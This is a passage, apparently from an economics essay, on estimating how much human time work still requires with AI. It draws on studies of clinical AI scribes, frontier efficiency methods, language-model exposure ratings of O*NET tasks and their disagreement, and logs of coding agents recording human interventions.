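Observational studies give a better idea of where the freed time went, although clinicians who volunteer for a new tool may differ from those who don't. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who did not. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer on the electronic record as a whole. They saw about half an extra patient a week and did not significantly reduce their work outside hours. At that rate, a clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save about 40 minutes on the record. If a visit takes 20 to 30 minutes, the extra half visit would use only 10 to 15 of those minutes.

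Clinicians may have spent much of the rest in the consulting room. In Tan's study, documentation fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per consultation, and clinicians looked at the patient for 77% of the visit instead of 70%. Neither the length of the visit nor the total time per patient changed significantly, but the study had too few consultations to rule out a small saving. Total time fell by an estimated 0.6 minutes, with a range from a fall of 2.6 to a rise of 1.4. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, which also used continuous observation, found that documentation fell by 42.7 seconds per consultation and total consultation time did not change. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe spent 15.9% less time in notes per appointment, but their appointments were as long as other clinicians' and they saw no more patients.

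As with Gans's lawyer, unchanged hours are poor evidence that the work still needs that much time. The clinicians could have ended visits earlier, but they chose not to or kept to the scheduled length.

The fall in documentation time puts an upper limit on how much of the old note-writing was necessary. If physicians produced acceptable notes in 90% of the old time, at least 10% of that time was unnecessary with this technology, and some of the other 90% may have been too. In simulated visits for *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, an AI scribe cut documentation time by 69.1%. Rotenstein and colleagues cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation per eight hours of patient care, so a cut that large would free about 95 minutes, compared with the 16 to 20 minutes seen in practice.

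Part of that gap is unrelated to h. Doctors in the general practice study sometimes forgot to turn the scribe on or had technical trouble, and visits without the scribe lower the average saving. Other parts are related to h, such as the checking that real patients require. Doctors in that study had to review every summary, and the summaries often missed non-verbal cues. Physicians in the trial of Nabla and DAX reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". A physician who signed every draft unread would save more time, but the notes might no longer meet the standard.

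Timing only the clinician can also miss time saved by other people. The Wisconsin health system had been paying virtual scribes to write clinicians' notes remotely. As it extended the AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number using virtual scribes fell from 250 to 35. The hours those scribes no longer worked are part of the fall in human time per visit, but the 20 minutes saved by clinicians doesn't include them.

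### Frontier methods: comparing the best existing practice

Another way to tell which work is necessary and which is habit is to find someone who does the same job with fewer people. In Hammer's account, Ford was planning to cut its accounts payable department to about 400 people when its managers learned that Mazda's had five. Even after allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford reckoned its department was five times as big as it should be.

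Frontier methods make this comparison systematic. Data envelopment analysis, which Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced in 1978, evaluates a set of comparable units, such as clinics. For each unit, it finds the least input that any unit in the set, or a blend of them, would need to produce the same output.

| Clinic | Staff hours | New patients | Follow-up visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 160 |
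| B | 100 | 120 | 40 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 75 |

Clinic A has the most visits, 200, compared with 160 at B, but B sees three times as many new patients, who usually take longer. Counting visits alone would therefore underrate B. The analysis rates both clinics as fully efficient, because no blend of the other clinics could match either one's output in fewer hours. Nobody has to decide how many follow-ups a new patient is worth to get this result.

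A clinic working A's way for 37.5 hours would handle 15 new patients and 60 follow-ups, and one working B's way for 37.5 hours would handle 45 and 15. Together they would match C's output of 60 new patients and 75 follow-ups in 75 hours, so C's efficiency score is 0.75. In general, the method finds the smallest fraction θ of a unit's input that a weighted combination of the units would need to produce at least as much of every output. This version assumes that a clinic can scale its work up or down without changing its efficiency.

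How the 0.75 relates to h depends on the technology. If A and B had automated their notes and C had not, 0.75 would be an upper limit on C's human-required share with the tools A and B use. If none of them had automated anything, 0.75 would measure slack in the old way of working. A clinic that bought software and reorganised in the same month could easily credit the software with the savings from both.

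The method treats every gap as inefficiency, including gaps due to luck. If clinic A happened to have an easy week, C would look worse than it is. Stochastic frontier analysis, which two groups of economists proposed independently in 1977, tries to separate the two. It models each unit's hours as

ln(hours) = ln(frontier hours) + v + u

The frontier hours depend on the unit's output. The term v is random noise, which can be positive or negative, and u is inefficiency, which can only add hours. If many units use far more hours than expected and few use far fewer, the model attributes the imbalance to inefficiency. The estimate requires data from many more than three clinics, and it depends on the shape the analyst assumes for the frontier and the distributions assumed for v and u.

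Both methods also need a measure of quality, or the most careless unit will set the frontier. For example, comparing medical reviewers only by time per case would have made Cigna's doctors, who signed cases in batches, the benchmark for other reviewers.

Even with perfect data, frontier methods measure efficiency only against existing practice. Suppose a fourth clinic, D, opens and handles 160 new patients and 200 follow-ups in 100 staff hours, because it has dropped a form that the other three still fill in by hand and uses software for most of the scheduling. D could do C's work in 37.5 hours, so C's score falls from 0.75 to 0.375. A and B, which had looked fully efficient, fall to 0.80 and 0.75. The three older clinics haven't changed, and no analysis of their records before D opened could have shown that the form was unnecessary.

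## Rating tasks for exposure to AI

Timing people is slow, and it shows only how they work now. Exposure ratings avoid both problems because the rater judges each task from a short written description instead of observing someone do it. Thousands of these judgments can cover a whole economy cheaply, especially when the rater is a language model. But the results depend heavily on the rater and the wording of the question, and even a perfect rating would leave h uncertain.

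### From task descriptions to a score

The task descriptions usually come from O*NET, which the US Department of Labor maintains. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in O*NET, or about 18.5 per occupation. One task for credit analysts, for example, is to analyse credit data and financial statements to determine the risk of lending.

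The standard way of rating these tasks comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Raters put each task into one of three groups:

- **E0, no exposure:** a language model would save little or no time, or would lower the quality.
- **E1, direct exposure:** a chatbot alone could cut the time by at least half at equal quality.
- **E2, exposure with added software:** a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of one could.

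Equal quality means the recipient of the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters had the ChatGPT of early 2023 in mind. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily.

An occupation's score is the share of its tasks that are exposed, with O*NET's "core" tasks counting twice as much as its "supplemental" ones. There are three versions, which differ in how much credit they give to E2:

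α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Human raters' scores averaged 0.15 on α, 0.31 on β and 0.47 on ζ across all tasks. GPT-4's scores for the same tasks averaged 0.14, 0.35 and 0.56. Using β, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least a tenth of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where more than half were exposed.

Despite these similar averages, the human raters and GPT-4 disagreed a lot about individual tasks. On α, they agreed 80.8% of the time. But each put only about 15% of tasks in E1, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by labelling tasks at random at those rates. That makes Cohen's kappa about 0.23, compared with more than 0.89 for the observers who timed nurses in Sydney.

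The human raters were the researchers and annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew the technology better than they knew most of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that people and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks where a regulation or norm calls for human oversight, judgment or empathy, and those tasks matter a great deal for h.

Counting tasks also gives a different score from counting minutes. In the insurance claim, for example, a rater might put reading and drafting in E1, gathering files in E2 (because it needs software with access to the insurer's systems), and deciding and signing off in E0.

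| Score | As a share of the five steps | As a share of the 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| β | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| ζ | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Both columns use the same ratings, but the scores differ because reading and drafting are only two of the five steps and take 65 of the 100 minutes. Counting tasks therefore understates exposure here, though it would overstate exposure in an occupation whose exposed tasks were short.

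### From exposure to the human-required share

Suppose the ratings are all correct and exposed tasks take up half of working time. AI can cut the time for those tasks by at least half, so they will take between zero and a quarter of the original total. The other tasks missed the threshold, so AI cuts their time by less than half, if at all, and they will take between a quarter and a half of the original total. Adding the two gives an h between 0.25 and 0.75, so the speedup is at least 1.33 and could approach 4.

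More generally, if a fraction e of working time is exposed, then

(1 − e)/2 ≤ h ≤ 1 − e/2

| Share of time exposed (e) | Possible h | Possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 1.7 to 10 |
| 1.0 | 0 to 0.50 | 2 to no limit |

The range for h is always 0.5 wide, and a higher exposure score lowers the range without narrowing it. The insurance claim, with 80% of its time exposed, had an h of 0.28 once sign-off and checking were counted. That is inside the range, but an h of 0.15 or 0.55 would have fitted the same ratings equally well.

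Setting h to 1 − e treats exposed time as automated time. With half of working time exposed, this gives 0.5, the middle of the range. The estimate is correct only if the time saved on tasks below the threshold equals the time people still spend on tasks above it, and the ratings contain no information about either.

A task that AI could shorten by 40% doesn't fit any of the rubric's three descriptions, and raters who have to choose will probably put it in E0. E0 therefore probably includes some tasks with more than the "no or minimal" time savings the rubric describes. If that description were accurate for every E0 task, the unexposed half of the work would stay at its full length and the speedup would be at most 2.

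Adding more thresholds would narrow the ranges for h and the speedup. Suppose AI could cut the time needed by at least half for 50% of the work, by a quarter to a half for another 20%, and by less than a quarter for the remaining 30%. Then h would lie between about 0.33 and 0.70, and the speedup between 1.4 and 3.1. These ranges depend on raters being able to reliably tell a 20% saving from a 30% one from a one-sentence description of the task.

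These ranges also assume that the time for each task is independent of the tasks next to it, which isn't true when adjacent tasks share one check, as in the chaining model.

The rubric also leaves out accountability. A software decision on a claim would pass the rubric's test of equal quality if the claimant couldn't tell that software had made it, even in a state where the law requires a person to decide. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find in *What Work Does Generative AI Do* that adoption is lowest in personal services and in tasks that involve manual activity or direct contact with people or equipment. They note that some of this work involves care or safety, where responsibility or liability may limit the use of AI. If the law or a liability rule requires a person's time, h could exceed the range that the ratings imply.

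### Nine models rate the same work

Most researchers now use language models as raters, so the choice of model can affect the ratings. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) measured how much. They took 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or persuading people, from a British survey of workers. They paired each activity with 25 broad groups of occupations, because selling, for example, means something different for a software engineer than for a plumber. Nine models from three companies rated all 1,100 pairs under the same instructions.

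The threshold was a 25% time saving instead of 50%, and each model gave probabilities instead of a single label. Exposure with added software counted half as much as direct exposure, so if a model gave a cell a 20% chance of no exposure, 50% of direct exposure and 30% of exposure with added software, the cell scored 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. Henseke and colleagues then averaged the cell scores for each surveyed worker, weighting activities by how important the worker said they were.

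The models ranked work by exposure in a similar order. The rank correlation between any two of them (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation) was between 0.74 and 0.92, with a median of 0.81. But their scores differed so much that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

That gap looks bigger than it is because many jobs score just below 0.5, so a small increase in all the scores moves many of them above it. The models' average scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.30 would put 2% of jobs above 0.5, while an average of 0.46 would put 34% there. The averages are more relevant to a speedup forecast, but the highest is still more than 50% higher than the lowest.

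The threshold matters about as much as the model. When Henseke and colleagues raised it from a 25% to a 50% saving, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, but the ranking of jobs barely changed.

The 44 activities also account for only about a third of working hours, by Henseke and colleagues' estimate, and their index assumes that the rest is equally exposed. Without that assumption, a job that scores 0.4 could have from 13% to 80% of its time exposed.

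### When models disagree about the order too

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, apply the Eloundou rubric to the same O*NET tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, from 0.14 to 0.51, and the two models that agreed least gave the same label to only 57% of tasks. In a comparison of US counties, the estimated effect of exposure on employment was negative and statistically significant with one model's ratings, but positive and not significant with another's.

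In *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the models disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that combine cognitive and physical tasks, and agreed more about purely physical and purely linguistic work. Lund and colleagues suggest that the rubric works badly for jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, relationships and judgment, which a list of separate tasks leaves out. If so, the ratings are least reliable for the work that needs the most human judgment.

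The study by Yin and colleagues seems to contradict the finding that rankings are stable. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* quotes Yin as saying the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other". For example, Claude 4.5 ranks accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate their cells with both their own rubric and the original Eloundou rubric. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.57, lower than for any two of the nine models under the same instructions, so changing the question altered the order more than changing the model did. Some of the drop is an artefact, because the Eloundou rubric has so few possible scores that it produces many ties. The average score also rose to 0.54 with the Eloundou rubric,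 above all nine models' averages, although that rubric has the harder test of halving the time a task takes.

A different, carefully specified rubric can produce much closer agreement between models. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates how feasible it would be for AI to learn each O*NET task by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts. The occupation scores from its main model had correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 with those from two others. The three models' average occupation scores were also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1. But these scores don't measure how much human time a task would still need, and three models can agree on a wrong answer.

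### Errors that averaging can't remove

Henseke and colleagues write the rating that model r gives to cell c as

G_c(r) = G*_c + b_c + δ_c(r) + u_c(r)

G*_c is the true exposure. The term u is an error specific to one model rating one cell, including the randomness in text generation. The term δ is a systematic tendency of a model, a version or a company's models, such as scoring everything high. The term b is an error that every model makes.

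Repeating the ratings under different conditions shows how much each source of variation affects them. The table gives the reliability of a single rating, meaning how similarly two ratings rank the cells when only one condition changes.

| What changes | Reliability of one rating |
|---|---|
| Random seed (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.96 |
| Random seed (GPT-4o) | 0.89 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.85 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.84 |
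| Company | 0.76 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.75 |

Running the same model several times gives false reassurance, because its answers barely change. Using one model from each company isn't enough either, since two generations of Google's models differ from each other as much as models from different companies do.

Averaging over models does reduce u and δ. About a quarter of the variance in the ratings came from the models, and 72% of that quarter was specific to one model rating one cell. Errors of this kind partly cancel. If k models are equally reliable and a single one has reliability ρ, their average has reliability

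kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.75 and nine models, this comes to 0.96.

Averaging the ratings does not remove b, the error the models share. Language models learn from overlapping text, including articles about which jobs AI will affect. If those articles exaggerate how well AI drafts contracts, all nine models may overrate contract drafting by a similar amount. Their average would then be precise but too high. The ratings alone can't reveal this, because they would look the same if contract drafting really were that exposed.

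Henseke and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Their index correlated at about 0.76 with the human-rated version of the Eloundou scores and 0.75 with the GPT-4 version, so the agreement isn't just between language models. It also predicted which workers reported using AI, even after allowing for nine other exposure measures. But people read the same articles that the models were trained on, and might be more likely to call software "AI" if they have heard that AI does that kind of work. This evidence also concerns only which jobs are more exposed than others, not whether the estimated level of exposure is right.

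To carry the models' disagreement into later results, Henseke and colleagues run each analysis nine times and combine the results with a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin devised for missing data:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance of the combined estimate, W is the average sampling variance, B is the variance between the models' estimates, and m is the number of models. Suppose nine models give average exposures with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the sampling error on each is 0.005. The combined standard error is then about 0.053. Nearly all of it comes from B, so surveying ten times as many workers would hardly change it.

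Disagreement between the models affects some results much more than others. After 2022, pay in more exposed British occupations fell by about 2% relative to less exposed ones, continuing an earlier trend. All nine models showed a fall, and their disagreement accounted for only about 5% of the variance. Once the analysis allowed for remote work, seven models showed a significant rise in job adverts for more exposed occupations, and two showed a slight fall. Disagreement accounted for 98% of the variance in this case, and the combined estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

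Henseke and colleagues call this use of the formula pragmatic. They picked the nine models by hand, so the interval describes the spread among those nine, not among all the models someone might use. The interval also leaves out b, so it is best read as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

### Software that nobody has built yet

Exposure scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the rater, as another index shows. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 O*NET tasks, using a process that anyone can rerun as AI improves. The models had to imagine a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software but has no custom connection to a company's internal systems. They split each task into two to five parts and based the rating on whichever part takes up most of the time, so that a small drafting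 component couldn't make a mostly physical task look exposed. To score an occupation, the researchers weighted its tasks by time, which they estimated from how often workers said they do each one. This is better than counting all tasks equally, but the estimates are imperfect because a frequent task can still be short.

Some scores differ greatly from the 2023 scores. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

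Most of the difference from 2023 came from tasks that would need added software or the ability to interpret images. GPT-4 placed 41% of tasks in this group, while the newer models placed 12% to 24% there. The usual practice is to give these tasks half credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit and counted the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Credit for tasks that need added software or vision | 2023 scores | New index | New index, adjusted to Claude usage |
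|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

With the 2023 scores, changing only how much credit is given changes the count more than thirteenfold. Mouchel and colleagues argue that the right amount of credit depends on what the index is for, so it can't be settled by evidence.

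For estimating h, though, the purpose of the estimate determines how much credit to give tasks that need added software. They should get no credit if the software doesn't exist and the estimate is for today, and full credit if the forecast assumes that someone will build it. Half credit doesn't correspond to any particular technology, so β is a poor starting point for h. Reporting two estimates, one with the software and one without, would be clearer.

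The last column gives more weight to the models whose ratings best matched what people use Claude for, in an attempt to tie the scores to behaviour. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use under the measure's rules, so the fit favoured the model that gave the lowest scores, which received half the weight. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, also point out that scores built from a platform's conversations partly reflect who its users are. When they changed only the platform, their estimate of how employment had moved since ChatGPT's release differed by a factor of 1.9. Mouchel and colleagues therefore also publish the index without the adjustment, and recommend that version for describing what AI can do.

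### Rating human involvement directly

Exposure ratings concern the time AI could save. One could instead have raters judge how much a task needs a person, which sounds closer to h. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, did this with a five-point Human Agency Scale:

- **H1:** the AI agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
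- **H3:** the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the agent needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues used O*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they recruited workers through two freelance platforms and LinkedIn. Each worker described their job in a short recorded interview, confirmed that they knew the tasks, and then rated how much collaboration with an AI system each task would need "to complete this task effectively". After dropping occupations with fewer than ten participants, the researchers had ratings from 1,500 workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Separately, 52 researchers and engineers who had worked on AI agents rated the same tasks for what was technically feasible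 at the time, and at least two of them rated each task.

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5%, and experts chose a higher level for the remaining quarter or so. Equal partnership (H3) was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. H1 was the experts' most common choice in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Some of the largest disagreements were in occupations like these, where experts thought AI could do most of the tasks alone.

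Workers know details of the job that experts don't, and experts know more about the technology, so either group could be right about a given task. The workers' answers also mix need with preference. The question is about how much collaboration the task would need, but Shao and colleagues interpret the answers as the level workers want. In the interviews, 28% of participants voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of those, 45% didn't trust its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16% missed human qualities in it. Distrust of accuracy is relevant to h, because unreliable output takes time to check, but fear of losing a job may well affect the rating without being relevant to h.

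The experts also disagreed among themselves, with an agreement of 0.51 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Their ratings describe the agents of early 2025, and some are already out of date, such as the finding that mathematicians' work mostly needs continuous human involvement.

A similar problem appears when language models do the rating. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, had fourteen models score work on several dimensions. The reliability of a single model was 0.81 for exposure to language models but only 0.57 for "human complementarity", the lowest of any dimension. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.11, so a high exposure score is little help in judging whether a task also needs a person. Handling customer complaints, for example, scores high on both.

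Even if everyone agreed on a task's level on the Human Agency Scale, that level wouldn't convert into hours. A task that AI could do alone except for a legally required ten-second signature would be H4, because the agent can't complete it without human input. A report that a person and an agent spend an afternoon writing together would be only H3, though it takes far more human time. H3 also describes a partnership that does better than either partner alone, while h is the least human time needed to meet a fixed standard. If the agent's own report already met that standard, the person's afternoon would improve the result but wouldn't count towards h.

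Li and colleagues come closer to estimating how much of a person's time a task still needs. They treat a task as a set of classification decisions, such as identifying which of several defects a part has. They surveyed 3,778 people with expert knowledge of the work about how accurate those decisions must be, then measured how much uncertainty AI leaves for a person to resolve. Choosing among eight equally likely defects takes three yes-or-no questions. If software narrows the choice to two, one question remains, and if the person's time falls in proportion, the task takes them a third as long as before.

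So far Li and colleagues have applied this only to computer vision, in 420 tasks. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that makes up about 11% of the labour cost of those tasks, mostly by automating only part of a task. That leaves more work with people than h implies, because firms stop automating when further accuracy costs more than it saves. The method also requires the software to be right when it narrows the options to two. If it sometimes rules out the true defect, a person has to check all eight.

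### Comparing jobs and forecasting speedups

Many uses of exposure ratings need only a ranking. To decide which workers to offer retraining first, a government has to know whether paralegals are more exposed than plumbers, but it doesn't need an exact score for either. Henseke and colleagues take this view and use only percentile ranks in their main analyses. The order of jobs was also similar when they repeated the exercise with an international survey that used different tasks. Across groups of similar jobs, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94.

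This defence works as long as the ranking is stable. Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't stable under every rubric, and it can also change with the credit given to tasks that need unbuilt software. Across occupations, the usage-adjusted index of Mouchel and colleagues has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 scores when those tasks get half credit, but 0.54 when they get none.

A speedup forecast depends on the scores themselves, not just on how they rank jobs. Suppose one rater's scores imply an h of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for three jobs, and another's imply 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both raters rank the jobs identically, but the first set gives speedup ceilings of 10, 5 and 3.3, while the second gives 2.5, 2 and 1.7. If we treat the averages found by Yin and colleagues as shares of time, an exposure of 0.14 would allow a speedup between 1.1 and 2.3, and an exposure of 0.51 would allow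 one between 1.3 and 4.1. Anyone who didn't know which model to trust would have to allow for the whole range from 1.1 to 4.1, including in a growth forecast built on the same scores.

Rankings could still help if someone measured h directly in a few jobs. If one job had an h of 0.2 and another an h of 0.5, a job ranked between them would presumably have an h between those values, and a ceiling between 2 and 5. The same approach could work for any list of tasks, including one for AI research. But it requires the order of jobs by exposure to match their order by h. Work like handling complaints scores high on both exposure and the need for people, which is a reason to doubt that the two orders match.

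## What logs of deployed AI agents show

Unlike exposure ratings, logs of AI agents record real jobs, including when a person stepped in. Most of this evidence is about programming, the main use of agents so far. It is hard to measure h from logs because h is a ratio of human hours and a log mostly records what the agent did.

### What a log records and what it misses

Someone using a coding agent types a request, and the agent then works alone, reading files, editing code and running tests. Each of these actions is a tool call. A turn runs from the request until the agent stops, and a session is a series of turns. The log timestamps each event, including every intervention, which is any point where a person approves, answers, corrects or stops the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's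 coding agent, and found that a typical session has about four turns and each request sets off about ten actions. A typical log therefore holds about forty actions by the agent and four messages from the person.

Session logs don't record a lot of the human work involved in using an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A session log includes the planning conversation, but not the time spent writing standing instructions before the session, watching the agent without interrupting it, or reading the code in another program.

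The time a person spends waiting for an agent is also ambiguous in a log. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 people whose agents kept them waiting for between 15 seconds and several minutes. If an agent ran for 45 seconds, the log can't show whether the person watched it, answered an email or did nothing.

Logs built from pull requests have different gaps. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people can discuss before someone merges it into the main version. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) counts a comment as an intervention if it mentions the agent by name, and treats several comments before the same agent session as one event. It leaves out discussion between people, so two engineers could spend half an hour arguing about whether they want the change at all, which is arbitration, without adding to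 the count.

Logs also don't record errors that nobody noticed, so a session in which the user missed a mistake looks the same as one in which the agent made none.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

The largest study of interventions is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software made through Anthropic's public API, as well as Claude Code sessions, including a sample of 500,000. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

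The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Other measures moved a lot.

| Measure | From | To | What the two figures compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | Late September 2025 and early January 2026 |
| Interventions per session among Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |
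| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | about 20% | over 40% | Users with under 50 sessions and with about 750 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% | New and experienced users |

Turn length, the most quoted of these figures, has the weakest connection to h. It measures the agent's time, so a faster model would shorten turns without changing what the person does. Only one turn in a thousand lasts as long as the times in the first row.

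The fall in interventions is more relevant. Anthropic's staff stepped in 39% less often, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People apparently gave less help and got better results, as we would expect if h were falling. But fewer interventions may not mean less human work, since three careful reviews can take longer than five quick answers. Anthropic's staff are also not typical users.

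Approvals and interruptions need to be read together, because experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, users' attention drops less than their approvals do, because the logs don't record watching unless the user interrupts.

In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. This is a share of actions, not of time, so it doesn't measure h. Someone could type one sentence, leave the agent to make 100 tool calls, and have all 100 count as involving a human. Anthropic's manual checks also found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats such estimates as upper bounds. The rate fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones, probably because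 approving every step of a long job is tedious. The lower rate doesn't mean that complex jobs need less of a person's time.

Independent logs support some of these findings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. But Claude stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5%. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than people interrupted. The two studies covered different users and may also have used different rules for what counts as a question.

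Baumann and colleagues also counted pushback, meaning messages sent after a turn ends that correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns. An analyst who counted only interruptions would miss about nine in ten user objections.

Counting decisions instead of events gives another figure. In its June study, Anthropic had a classifier list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages don't measure time spent. The result fits Liang's idea that specifying what is wanted stays with people longest.

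### Why the agent stops

Anthropic's February study also grouped the reasons for Claude's stops, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A person's decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A person's decision |
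| To request credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% | A person's decision |

Choices, vague requests and approvals account for 59% of stops, and all three are arbitration as defined earlier. Diagnostic information and missing access account for another 33%. Better integration could supply much of that, because an agent that can run a test itself doesn't need someone to run it and paste in the result. The remaining 8% of stops had other reasons.

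This split is rough. Some of the 59% isn't necessary, because a user who always takes the agent's recommended approach could have let it choose. But a company may withhold the password to its live database on purpose, in which case handing it over is a decision that better integration shouldn't remove.

More importantly, the table gives shares of stops, not of minutes, so we can't tell from it how much time better integration would save. Suppose each decision takes a person one minute and fetching a test result or a password takes five. In 100 stops, the decisions take 59 minutes and the fetching takes 165, so decisions make up only 26% of that time and better integration could save most of the rest. With the same shares of stops, if decisions took five minutes and fetching took one, decisions would make up 90% of the time and integration would save very little.

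Some of the reasons people gave for interrupting Claude, again as classified by Claude, have nothing to do with judgment. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements.

Few studies time the person as well as the agent. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) timed both as 20 people each completed 20 tasks on websites with an agent's help. On the ten tasks the researchers set, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, people accounted for an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps and 23.9 of the 117 seconds. On tasks people chose themselves, they accounted for 13.8 of 85.5 seconds.

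The share of steps (18%) happens to be close to the share of time (20%). But 20% is the person's share of the time with the agent, and h is measured against the time the task took without it. If people could do the set tasks alone in 60 seconds, 23.9 seconds of human time would be 40% of that. If they also had to watch the agent throughout to know when to take over, they spent 117 seconds on a task they could have done alone in 60.

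### Turning a log into an estimate of h

To get from a log to h, an analyst has to choose a type of task, count the interventions that each finished task needed, estimate how long each one took, add the human work outside the log, and divide by the time the task took by hand:

h ≈ (n₁m₁ + n₂m₂ + … + U) / T

Here n₁ is the number of necessary interventions of one type per finished task, m₁ is the number of human minutes each one takes, and so on for the other types. U is the human time that the log doesn't record, and T is the time the same task took before automation.

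Suppose a programmer takes 240 minutes to fix a certain kind of bug by hand. With an agent, the log records three interventions of four minutes each. The table adds the unlogged work one item at a time.

| What the estimate includes | Human minutes | h | Speedup ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged interventions only | 12 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Also 12 minutes of working out what to ask for | 24 | 0.10 | 10 |
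| Also 24 minutes of reading the code elsewhere | 48 | 0.20 | 5 |
| Also an average of 12 minutes of later corrections | 60 | 0.25 | 4 |

The log by itself overstates the ceiling fivefold, although it is accurate about everything it records.

Even the four minutes per intervention would usually be a guess. The time between the agent's stop and the person's next message can be too high an estimate if the person took a break, or too low if they read the agent's work while it was still running.

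#### Approval settings

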